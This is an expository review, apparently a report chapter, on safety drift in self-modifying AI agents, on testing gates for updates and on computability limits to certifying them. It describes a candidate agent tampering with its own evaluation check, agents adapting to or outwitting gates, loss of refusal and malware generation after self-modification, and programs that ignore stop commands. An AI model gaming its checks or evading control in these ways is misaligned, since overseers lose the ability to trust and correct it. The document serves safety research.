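An agent can become dangerous because an attacker feeds it malicious material, or through ordinary work with no attacker involved. The first is a security problem, and the operator can try to keep attackers out, but this does not prevent the second. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore measure the two causes separately. Much of the evidence they review concerns attacks.

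SkillMisevo-Bench is a benchmark for agents that write reusable skills. After three malicious learning tasks, harmful behaviour appeared in 35.3% of later tests that started in a clean session, and after nine tasks, in 41.3%. The rate was already 16.0% for agents that had seen no malicious tasks, so only the increase above that can be due to the attack.

In the experiments on Absolute-Zero, SEAgent, SE-Agent's memory and AFlow, nobody attacked the agent while it was changing, and harmful requests came only in the safety tests. The poisoned GitHub projects were an attack. The handwritten memories fall in between, because the scenario has no attacker but the researchers chose memories that would mislead. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which experience from harmless tasks reduced the safety of agents that browse the web or act in physical settings. In another benchmark they describe,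 12 models decided which of a user's ordinary claims to store. Later answers failed in 71.9% of the episodes in which the model had stored a claim and in 45.0% of the others. Because the models made that choice themselves, the episodes may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not prove that storing the claim caused the failures.

So drift without an attacker does happen. How common it is remains unknown, because researchers have mostly examined systems they chose for the purpose, over short periods. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to find out:

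- The agent learns from a stream of ordinary successes, failures, refusals and corrections that contains nothing malicious.
- Evaluators repeat one fixed set of safety probes as the agent changes, under a fixed policy on what it may do.
- The agent's software records every candidate update, including the rejected ones, along with the rule that chose between them.

Records of rejected updates would help locate the fault. If the agent discarded safe candidates, the selection rule needs repair, but a better rule would not help if no safe candidate was ever proposed. The rule also needs a version number, because some agents revise how they score themselves, and a rising score could then mean only that the standard has changed.

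Boundary drift, one of the proposed measures, is the distance between the agent's initial and later decisions on the fixed probes. If CodeBot decided differently on 12 of 200 probes in June, a simple version of the measure would be 6%. The measure counts both improvements and regressions, so somebody would still have to check which the 12 changes were. The Absolute-Zero runs came closest to the whole design, with harmless practice and the same probes every 10 steps, but they had no record of rejected updates.

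### The Moltbook trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim than any of these experiments could support. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot have all three of the following properties:

- continuous self-evolution, meaning that the agents keep learning
- complete isolation, meaning that no human correction comes in
- safety invariance, meaning that the agents stay as safe as they were

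This result depends on particular definitions and assumptions, so it is not a theorem about self-modifying systems in general. A general theorem would settle a large part of the certification question.

The argument begins with an ideal distribution π*, which gives each possible text the probability it ought to have by human standards of safety. Pₜ is the distribution from which the system draws its training data in round t. Wang and colleagues measure the lack of safety by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

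D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / Pₜ(z)]

where the sum runs over all texts z. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the system rarely produces texts that the ideal would often produce. A system is isolated if its next state Θₜ₊₁ depends on π* only through its present state Θₜ. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

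where I is mutual information, or how much the system's state reveals about human standards. In words, an isolated system cannot learn anything about those standards that it did not already contain.

This does not show that the system must forget anything, because the sign is "less than or equal to". If the designers include a safety filter that no update can change, the system could keep learning in isolation without the filter losing any information, though the filter might still handle new kinds of output badly. Wang and colleagues exclude this design by assuming that every agent retrains on the shared data in every round. They also define π* as one fixed distribution. The mutual information between a fixed object and anything else is zero, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 unless human standards are treated as uncertain. Even if they are, a system could contain perfect information about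 the standards and ignore it.

The case for actual decline is a separate argument about sampling. A system that trains on N of its own outputs will probably miss behaviour that it rarely shows. If some proper response makes up 1 in 10,000 outputs and the system trains on 10,000 of them, the probability that the response never appears is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

Wang and colleagues then assume that behaviour missing from the training data, along with everything similar to it, tends to become rarer still, apart from a small remainder. This assumption is plausible but close to the conclusion they want to prove. Their theorem covers only behaviour that is already very rare in the system and that the ideal would show more often. The formal corollary is therefore that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety, which is a weaker claim than the inevitable loss described in the paper's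 title and abstract.

The theorem's definition of safety is also a problem. A system that collapsed into repeating one harmless sentence would hurt nobody, but the theorem would count this as lost safety because the system would diverge enormously from π*. The definition also covers only a system's outputs, not whether an operator could stop the system or restore an earlier state.

The examples from Moltbook do not test the theorem, which is about models that retrain on their own outputs. In one example, agents adopted an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrine for it. In another, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and others joined in the joke while advising it to replace the key. Wang and colleagues classify that exchange as a collusion attack, which seems harsh, since replacing an exposed key is the correct advice. These are selected conversations,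 and the paper does not measure how often such behaviour occurs or compare it with the agents' earlier behaviour. The paper also reports erosion in two closed systems built on a model with 8 billion weights. That evidence is more relevant, but two small systems cannot establish an impossibility.

Chen and colleagues treat the trilemma as a constraint on design rather than a universal law, which seems right. Anyone who builds an isolated system that keeps retraining on its own output should expect to need some outside correction. But outside information is not enough. A refund agent in a real shop would not be isolated, and its customers' ratings are what would make it misbehave.

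### What the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple ways to remove the harm while keeping the agent's new experience. For memory, they told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. For workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the combining step. The last column below shows the improvement divided by the original loss.

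| Experiment | Measure | Before | After self-modification | With remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's memory | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| 40 cases with written memories | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| AFlow's workflow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Each instruction recovered roughly a quarter of what the agent had lost. A short round of extra safety training on the weights of one Absolute-Zero model raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A warning helped much more against malicious GitHub projects. When the prompt told agents to assess a project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0%. Agents may be much better at finding danger when told to look for it, but Qwen3-235B still accepted 31% of the malicious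 samples.

Liu and colleagues report that safety reminders worked unevenly on the newer models. The reminders cut GPT-5.2's unsafe rate from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 90% to 0% in sales, but only from 100% to 80% in medicine. A developer who tested the reminders only in sales would have thought they had solved the problem.

Controls built into the software look more promising. Chen and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, the agent's memory carried labels recording what each item could authorise. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0% across 350 pairs of tests, and the agent completed about as many authorised tasks as before. In the other, SafeEvolve, a system that repairs or retires suspicious skills, reduced harm in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also reduced successful use of what the agent had learned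 from 53.3% to 40.7%, so part of the reduction in harm came from the agent learning less.

### Refusal rates and controllability

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether an agent refuses a harmful request or does something harmful, not whether its operator can control it. SE-Agent wrote far more malware after its practice, but its weights had not changed, so its operator could have undone the change completely by deleting the memory and returning it to the "before" condition, which was tested without memory. An agent could also keep a perfect refusal rate while becoming less willing to stop when told to, and none of the benchmarks above would detect this.

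The shutdown test described earlier measures stopping, but Biyani and colleagues ran it on agents that had not modified themselves. Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of benchmarks and defences for self-modifying agents by the stages they test. Two groups partly tested rollback, but none tested it directly. None directly tested whether a deletion had removed an item's influence, and none tested whether a user could challenge what the agent had stored. The comparison covers selected studies, so a direct test may exist elsewhere. Shao and colleagues' deployment checklist calls for a tested rollback mechanism, but their experiments did not test one.

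One result in the survey suggests that rollback could fail in practice. Attackers planted harmful records in an agent's memory, and the agent turned them into reusable skills. When the researchers deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks that worked through those skills still succeeded, so an operator who restored only the memory would have wrongly believed the agent was clean.

Researchers could use existing methods to measure this for drift that occurs without an attacker. They could repeat the shutdown test every 10 steps of self-training, as Shao and colleagues did with HarmBench. Each time, they could also try to correct the agent and to restore its previous version, including its tools and workflow.

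## How errors add up when every change is tested

One remedy for drift is to test every update before the system adopts it. An agent proposes a change to itself, a gate tests the changed version and accepts or rejects it, and the agent proposes another. This loop would catch many of the losses described above if the gate tested for them. But it requires thousands of decisions about a system instead of one, and even a gate that is rarely wrong will make some mistakes over enough decisions.

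### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, runs a loop of this kind. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and use benchmark tests instead.

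The run starts with one simple agent, which has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its benchmark score and inversely proportional to the number of working offspring it already has, so the software sometimes picks a weaker agent with few offspring over a stronger one with many. Every agent always has some chance of selection. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.

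The new agent first attempts 10 tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the top two then attempts another 140. Every agent that runs and can still edit code stays in the archive, even if it scores below its parent. About half of the agents in the SWE-bench run qualified.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models stayed fixed, so the gains came from better tools and workflows. One of the new workflows makes several attempts at a problem and has a model choose the best. AFlow's search found a similar workflow, and with it most refusals disappeared. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour in their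 agents, but their benchmarks measured only coding and would not have detected a loss of refusals. In a side experiment, one candidate raised its score by interfering with the check used to evaluate it.

The Polyglot results also show how repeated selection can inflate the winning agent's score. The score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The agent with the highest of many noisy scores tends to have been partly lucky, and the agents may also have adapted to those 50 tasks.

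Stricter searches scored lower. The final SWE-bench score was 39.7% when Zhang and colleagues always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, and 23.0% when they kept only the latest working version. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. Later work on such systems includes *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which also combines features from different lineages.

### How quickly a small error rate accumulates

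Let u be the share of proposals that are unsafe, and d the gate's false acceptance rate. In any one round, the gate accepts an unsafe update with probability u × d. If the rounds are independent and neither rate changes, then

P(no unsafe update accepted in N rounds) = (1 − ud)^N

Suppose the update proposed in each round has a 10% chance of being unsafe (u = 0.1), and the gate accepts 1% of unsafe updates (d = 0.01). These values are invented but not pessimistic. The chance that the gate accepts an unsafe update in a given round is then 1 in 1,000.

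| Rounds | Chance that the gate has accepted no unsafe update |
|---|---|
| 80 (one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine) | 92% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,750 (a year of updates every five hours) | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

To have a 99% chance of getting through 5,000 rounds without accepting an unsafe update, the gate would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.002%. To demonstrate that rate under the zero-failure rule from the section on fixed versions, evaluators would have to test the gate on about 150,000 updates they knew to be unsafe, and it would have to reject them all. Those updates would also have to resemble the ones the agent will later propose. If the agent proposed unsafe updates half as often, the gate could have twice the false acceptance rate and the same chance of getting through.

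The formula counts any unsafe acceptance as failure, which may be too strict. If the gate accepts half of the safe proposals, 5,000 rounds produce about 2,250 safe updates and 5 unsafe ones. An unsafe update that makes CodeBot handle passwords slightly less carefully may do little damage before somebody reverses it, but one that weakens the gate raises d in every later round.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a gate often repeats the same tests and each version inherits most of its predecessor's code. Correlated errors can make a clean run more likely. If 1 gate in 100 accepts every unsafe update and the other 99 accept none, the average false acceptance rate is still 1%, but a developer who picks one of these gates at random has a 99% chance of a clean run over 5,000 rounds. The faulty gate would accept about 500 unsafe updates in that time. The expected number is 5, the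 same as with independent errors, but the harm is concentrated in a few systems.

Correlation is more harmful if the agent adapts to the gate. The agent keeps whatever passes, so its later proposals may increasingly exploit what the gate misses. If d rises from 1% to 5% after 250 rounds, the chance of a clean run over 500 rounds falls from 61% to 22%. The share of unsafe proposals could rise too, because an agent that has become less safe may propose worse changes.

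### Scrivens's two conditions

A gate can stop its errors accumulating by becoming stricter over time. Suppose its false acceptance rate is 1% in the first round, a quarter of that in the second, a ninth in the third, and so on. These rates never add up to more than about 1.6%, however long the loop runs. But a gate this strict may soon reject almost everything, including safe updates.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can avoid both problems indefinitely. Write δₙ for the gate's false acceptance rate in round n, and tₙ for the rate at which it accepts safe updates in that round. Scrivens requires that

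- the sum of all δₙ is finite, which leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe update
- the sum of all tₙ is infinite, so that the system never stops improving

The theorem concerns classifiers, meaning gates that measure some features of an update and accept or reject it on that basis. It assumes that the features of safe and unsafe updates overlap, so no measurement settles the matter with certainty. For such a gate, Scrivens shows that

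tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1

where C and β depend on how much the two kinds of update overlap. As the gate drives δₙ towards zero, it must also drive tₙ towards zero.

The proof starts from the likelihood ratio L(x), which is how many times more common the features x are among safe updates than among unsafe ones. If L never exceeded 20, a gate that accepted 1% of unsafe updates could accept at most 20% of safe ones. In general L has no maximum, so Scrivens instead assumes that the average of L^α over unsafe updates is finite for some α above 1. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals of products, then gives the bound with β = 1 − 1/α and C equal to that average raised to the power 1/α.

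The rest is a sum. If δₙ = c/n^p with p above 1, the false acceptance rates have a finite total. The acceptance rates for safe updates then add up to at most

C × c^β × (1 + 1/2^(pβ) + 1/3^(pβ) + …)

which is finite whenever pβ is above 1. For p = 2, this requires β to be above ½ and hence α above 2. Scrivens assumes enough overlap for a suitable α to exist, so the second condition fails.

Scrivens also calculates the limit for finite runs, because the theorem would matter little if the limit were extremely large. In the table below, the features of safe and unsafe updates follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart, and the gate spreads a total false acceptance of 1 evenly over the run. The last column gives the maximum number of safe updates that any classifier could be expected to accept, even if every proposal were safe.

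| Rounds | False acceptance rate per round | Highest possible acceptance rate for safe updates | Safe updates accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

For comparison, Scrivens credits a gate that measures how far an update moves the weights with about 500,000 in a million rounds.

### How far the theorem reaches

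The mathematics of the bound is standard, as Scrivens acknowledges, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. The "impossibility" result covers only false acceptance rates that fall at least as fast as c/n^p. Scrivens concedes that a gate whose rate falls more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), may satisfy both conditions, because that series also has a finite total. Such a gate would accept safe updates ever more rarely, but the total number accepted would still grow without limit. In its introduction, the companion paper on experiments nevertheless says that no classifier can meet both conditions.

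The risk condition also does not account for u. If the unsafe share of an agent's proposals falls quickly enough over time, the expected number of unsafe acceptances stays finite even if the gate never improves. The previous section gives little reason to expect this from an agent left to itself, but a designer might achieve it by restricting what the agent can propose.

Scrivens's main theorem assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe updates stay fixed. That assumption is questionable for a self-modifying system, since each accepted update changes the system that proposes the next one. An extension allows the distributions to change, but it requires that the two kinds of update never become too easy to tell apart and that δₙ fall faster. Scrivens offers the finite-run limit as an alternative that does not require fixed distributions. However, its formula uses the same trade-off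 between δ and t in every round, and the figures in the table hold only for normal distributions.

### Eighteen classifiers and three simulated robots

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests the theory on a neural network controller with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. A controller counts as unsafe if the robot enters an obstacle. Each proposed update adds random noise to the weights, and about 19% of these updates leave a safe controller safe.

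Three of the 18 gates were designed for this task and ran for 500 rounds. The first was a small network that Scrivens trained once. Its false acceptance rate averaged 37%, and the rates summed to 183.6. The second was retrained every 50 rounds and rejected everything after round 42. The third combined a safety rule from control engineering with an adaptive boundary. It accepted only 5% of safe updates, but its false acceptance rates still summed to 45.2.

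The other 15 were ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, random forests and a deeper neural network. They judged updates by the raw weights, 13 summary statistics, or both. Their summed false acceptance ranged from 49 to 89, and their summed acceptance of safe updates from 64 to 112. The deeper network classified all its training examples correctly but did no better than the rest.

Scrivens then trained five classifiers on each of three standard simulated-robot tasks: Reacher (an arm), Swimmer (a jointed swimmer) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner).

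| Task | Weights in the controller | Summed false acceptance | Summed acceptance of safe updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 496 | 46–58 | 54–67 |
| Swimmer | 1,408 | 62–92 | 70–108 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,824 | 146–180 | 139–168 |

On HalfCheetah, summed false acceptance exceeded summed acceptance of safe updates for all five classifiers. Safe and unsafe updates were separated by less than 0.1 standard deviations on all three tasks, so the features carried almost no information about safety. These results show that the classifiers were poor gates, but they would have been so even in a run of ten rounds.

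Scrivens marks every classifier as failing the two conditions by extrapolating from finite runs, which cannot settle whether an infinite sum converges. If a false acceptance rate stays constant, its sum must eventually pass any limit. The ordinary classifiers were not set up to become stricter, so they would have failed however accurate they were. In a test on artificial data with a separation of two standard deviations, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of safe updates and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it failed for the same reason.

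The "safe" and "unsafe" labels also came from a finite test. For the obstacle course, Scrivens ran each controller on 15 trajectories of 200 steps. If those were drawn at random from the situations the robot might meet, 15 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. On the three standard tasks, "safe" meant that average reward over 10 episodes reached a threshold, which measures competence more than safety. Both papers are preprints by a single author, and the experiments use small controllers and random changes, whereas a coding agent chooses its changes for a reason.

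The most important difference for certification is that developers' gates usually run the new version, whereas the 15 ordinary classifiers never ran the controller they were judging. Scrivens tried three gates that did run it, all based on methods from safe reinforcement learning. With short trial runs, all three accepted unsafe updates. When Scrivens gave them the full test that defined safety, two accepted no unsafe updates and still accepted some safe ones, but the third's summed false acceptance rose from 34 to 52. Scrivens says the two succeeded because they effectively ran the test that supplied the labels, and objects that this takes a lot of resources.

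### Can a gate escape by gathering more evidence?

Those two successes suggest a way around the theorem. Its bound holds for a fixed set of features, but a gate can test later updates for longer and so make safe and unsafe ones easier to tell apart. If a single test run separates their average results by s standard deviations, the average of m independent runs separates them by s√m. To accept half of all safe updates while keeping its false acceptance rate at δ, a gate would need

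m = (z/s)²

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. With s = 0.1, a false acceptance rate of 1% takes about 540 runs. A rate of one in a million takes about 2,260. The gate becomes 10,000 times stricter for roughly four times the work. So if the evidence grows a little each round, δₙ can have a finite total while the gate goes on accepting half of all safe updates, which satisfies both of Scrivens's conditions.

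Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, develop a gate on this principle. It accepts an update only if a statistical test shows that the new version beats the current one on a declared score. Each test has its own permitted error rate. With a total allowance of 5%, attempt number k could receive

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), almost everything cancels when the allowances are added, and the total never exceeds 5%. The probability of ever accepting an update that is no improvement is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most 5% too. This holds even if errors in different rounds are correlated, although each test must be valid given everything that happened before it.

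The number of comparisons needed to test an update grows slowly with the number of attempts. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, an update raises the average by 0.05, and the developer wants a 90% chance of accepting it. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, the developer needs about 9,500 paired comparisons on the first attempt and about 25,200 on the thousandth. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

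Wu and colleagues also prove a result that supports Scrivens for gates whose evidence does not grow. If there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one attempt can favour an update, and the permitted error rates have a finite total, the expected number of acceptances is finite. The proof does not give a practical stopping point, because for tests with 512 yes-or-no observations, the limit on expected acceptances is 5% of 2⁵¹², far more than any system could make. Wu and colleagues note that the result may not apply to a gate whose evidence increases.

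In their demonstration on a real learning system, they trained an image classifier, let the loop propose changes to its learning rate, and compared versions on 25,000 randomly drawn images per attempt. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain in the confirmation test, so the gate rejected it. Two attempts cannot show how often the gate errs over a long run. In one set of 2,000 simulated runs, a quick screening test accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. The full gate accepted none but needed about nine times as many comparisons. In other simulations, the strict error allowance made the gate miss many small improvements.

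Collecting more evidence therefore avoids the theorem's limit, provided the evidence is fresh and measures the right property. A gate of this kind certifies improvement only in the score the developer declared. If that score is coding accuracy, an update can legitimately pass even if it makes the agent more willing to write malware. The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot rewrite the gate, see the confirmation data or reset the count of attempts.

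Developers often require only that a new version be no worse than the last, as the plan for the lung-disease device Fibresolve did for particular groups of patients. Such a rule has to tolerate a small loss, because no finite test can show that two versions perform exactly the same. If the tolerance is one percentage point and each of ten updates lowers sensitivity by 0.8 points, all ten could pass, and a device that started at 92% would end at 84%. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with studying this problem in medical software in 2021, under the name "bio-creep". Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor would expose the loss.

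### When every accepted update improves the score

Even a gate that measures its score perfectly and accepts only changes that improve it can let a system get worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) is best known for a proof that no automated gate can judge every possible update correctly, but it also gives a simple example in which the gate makes no mistakes by its own standard.

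The gate tests a program on six tasks, each with a time limit. The timed score counts correct answers given within the limit, while the true score counts all correct answers, including late ones. The first version solves every task but answers only after the limit, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 6. Each update makes the program solve one more task immediately and get another wrong.

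| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each raises the timed score. It scores late and wrong answers the same, so turning a late answer into a wrong one does not lower the timed score. Repeating the tests with the same time limit would not help, because the measurements are already exact. The same pattern works for any even number of tasks. With 200 tasks, 100 consecutive updates could each raise the timed score while the true score fell from 200 to 100.

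The construction doesn't require an attacker or a program that tries to deceive the gate. It proves that such a sequence can exist but doesn't show how often real agents follow one. Cursor's Composer had a milder version of the problem because its reward didn't account for missing code.

A longer test reveals the loss because it also counts late answers. If the developer raises the time limit beyond the program's delay, the original scores 6 and the first update scores 5, so the gate would reject that update. Running the long test every round might be too slow, and Moser and colleagues suggest using it only occasionally. In the six-task example, a long test after every second update would find a loss of two tasks, and the developer could restore the original if someone had kept a copy.

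The longer test also has a limit, though, and a program that waits even longer would still appear to fail those tasks. An agent could also learn when the long tests happen and behave differently around them. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to that schedule. A developer could make the schedule harder to learn by choosing the rounds for long tests at random.

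## What computability theory rules out

Every gate described so far relies on a limited number of tasks, runs or seconds. Regulators cannot avoid these limits by using a program that reads the code of any AI system and always reports correctly whether people can control it. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions algorithms can answer, proves that no such program can exist. This does not imply that nobody can certify a system that keeps changing itself, although some authors draw that conclusion.

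### Rice's theorem

An algorithm decides a question if it always finishes and always gives the right answer. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm decides the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run forever. Running the program is not enough, because a program that has not finished after a year may still finish the next day.

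Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem covers only behaviour. An algorithm can check whether a program's code is under 100 lines long, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever print the letter X.

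The short program below shows why. It is adapted from *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

```
def program(input):
    program2(input)
    ignore_stop_commands()
```

Here `program2` can be any program that does not itself interfere with stop commands. The computer runs the lines in order, so it reaches the last one only if `program2` halts. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever start ignoring stop commands. When run on this program, the checker would return "yes" if `program2` halts and "no" if it runs forever. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

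If a program is going to ignore stop commands, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it happen, but no amount of running can confirm that it never will. This is a problem for regulators, because approval depends on confirming safety. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends the Rice–Shapiro theorem, an older result with the same pattern, to behaviour that outsiders can observe, such as what a program publishes.

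### The containment argument

CSER was replying to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. According to the paper, containing such a machine would require an algorithm that predicts whether running the machine's program on a given input will harm people, and blocks the program if so. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program and then harms people. Predicting whether HaltHarm will harm people would mean predicting whether the arbitrary program halts, so no algorithm can make the prediction in every case.

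That result concerns all possible programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. They consider this unavoidable if the machine is to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

CSER objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Researchers have likewise proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

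This reply is logically sound, but the assumption it rejects is realistic for coding agents. CodeBot is meant to write programs, and an agent with a command line can run whatever it writes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that when an agent couples a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can predict whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. An operator who wants a guarantee about CodeBot would therefore have to restrict which programs it can run, how long they can run, or what they can access.

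Even the containment argument does not rule out approval based on statistics. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could work with an arbitrarily small, but never zero, error rate. They also point out that people use smartphones every day without any formal guarantee that an app is safe, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

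### A candidate that consults the gate

A gate has a narrower task than a universal checker because it only compares a proposed update with the current version. Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate can do even this perfectly. They score a program 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A perfect gate would always finish, accept every update that raises the score, and reject all others.

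The proof constructs an update that any such gate will misjudge:

1. Let p be the current version, a program that outputs 0. Its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate q that contains the gate's code and can obtain its own. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such a program exists.
3. When q runs, it first runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
4. If the gate's verdict is "accept", q outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", q outputs 1.

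If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. It also works if the gate must decide whether a candidate is still controllable, because q could ignore stop commands if accepted and obey them if rejected.

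Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single gate, their theorem nearly restates Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit example of an update that defeats the gate. They compare this update to an agent that learns to predict and exploit its evaluator. They also wrote the proofs of their three main theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

The theorem rules out only a gate that avoids both kinds of error. A gate can avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. For certification, accepting a bad update is the more serious error. If the gate rejects q, the system keeps running p and loses one improvement, whereas accepting an uncontrollable version could be disastrous. A regulator can therefore still require a gate that never accepts an unsafe update, as long as the developer tolerates the loss of some safe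 ones. How many are lost depends on the gate's design. Gates that demand a formal proof must miss infinitely many real improvements, but nobody might ever have proposed those.

### Search, chance and human judgement

A less demanding procedure would only have to find one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains any, rather than judge every proposal correctly. Moser and colleagues prove that this is also impossible in general, even if the procedure can read the code that generates the proposals.

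The construction uses a list containing one special candidate followed by infinitely many copies of the current version. The candidate runs the search procedure and checks which proposal the procedure picks. If the procedure picks the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the procedure picks anything else, or nothing, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement that the procedure missed.

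Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and has at most a one-third chance of being wrong on any update. Another program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept the update if that probability is at least one half. This program would use no randomness and never be wrong, which the first theorem rules out. This does not conflict with the statistical gate of Wu and colleagues, which limits only false acceptances and may miss any number of small improvements.

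Keeping the gate secret makes the bad update harder to construct, but the update still exists. An agent that sees enough accepted and rejected proposals may also learn to predict the gate. If the gate remembers past proposals and changes its behaviour, a bad update exists for each state the gate can be in.

A gate that consults a person falls outside these theorems, because a person's judgement is not a fixed algorithm that always finishes. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But their theorems do not show that people judge updates well.

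### What limits make possible

The same paper shows that a reliable procedure exists once computation and the number of proposals are limited. Suppose each program may run for at most 1 million steps, the gate considers at most 100 proposals, and the agent has limited time to generate each one. The gate can then run the current version and every proposal, and accept the first proposal with a higher score. This procedure always finishes, accepts only updates that raise the score, and finds an improvement whenever the proposals include one.

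The self-referential trick now fails because the candidate has only 1 million steps in total. To learn the gate's verdict, it would have to run the gate, which may run up to 101 programs for up to 1 million steps each. The candidate therefore times out and scores 0.

This guarantee covers only the score within the limits. That score can rise with every update while the program gets worse at tasks that take longer, as in the six-task example in the previous section.

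Exact checking can also be far too slow. The result extends to agents that interact with an environment if there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, and the gate can calculate the environment's probabilities and rewards exactly. But an agent that can observe any of 10 things at each of 20 steps has up to 10²⁰ possible histories, so a computer that checked a billion per second could need about 3,200 years.

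### Can anyone predict whether safety will survive an update?

A gate examines an update that somebody has already proposed. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers whether an algorithm could tell beforehand that a safe system will still be safe after its next update. In the paper's model, an update rule takes the code of any version and produces the code of the next. This rule resembles f from the opening section, but with no record or feedback from outside.

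The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged, meaning that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. It makes these assumptions:

- What the next version does depends only on what the current version does, not on how somebody wrote its code.
- A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and the update leaves it unsafe.
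- The update makes at least one safe program unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status". The theorem requires only that some programs have the property and others lack it. The program that never answers has it, and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it.

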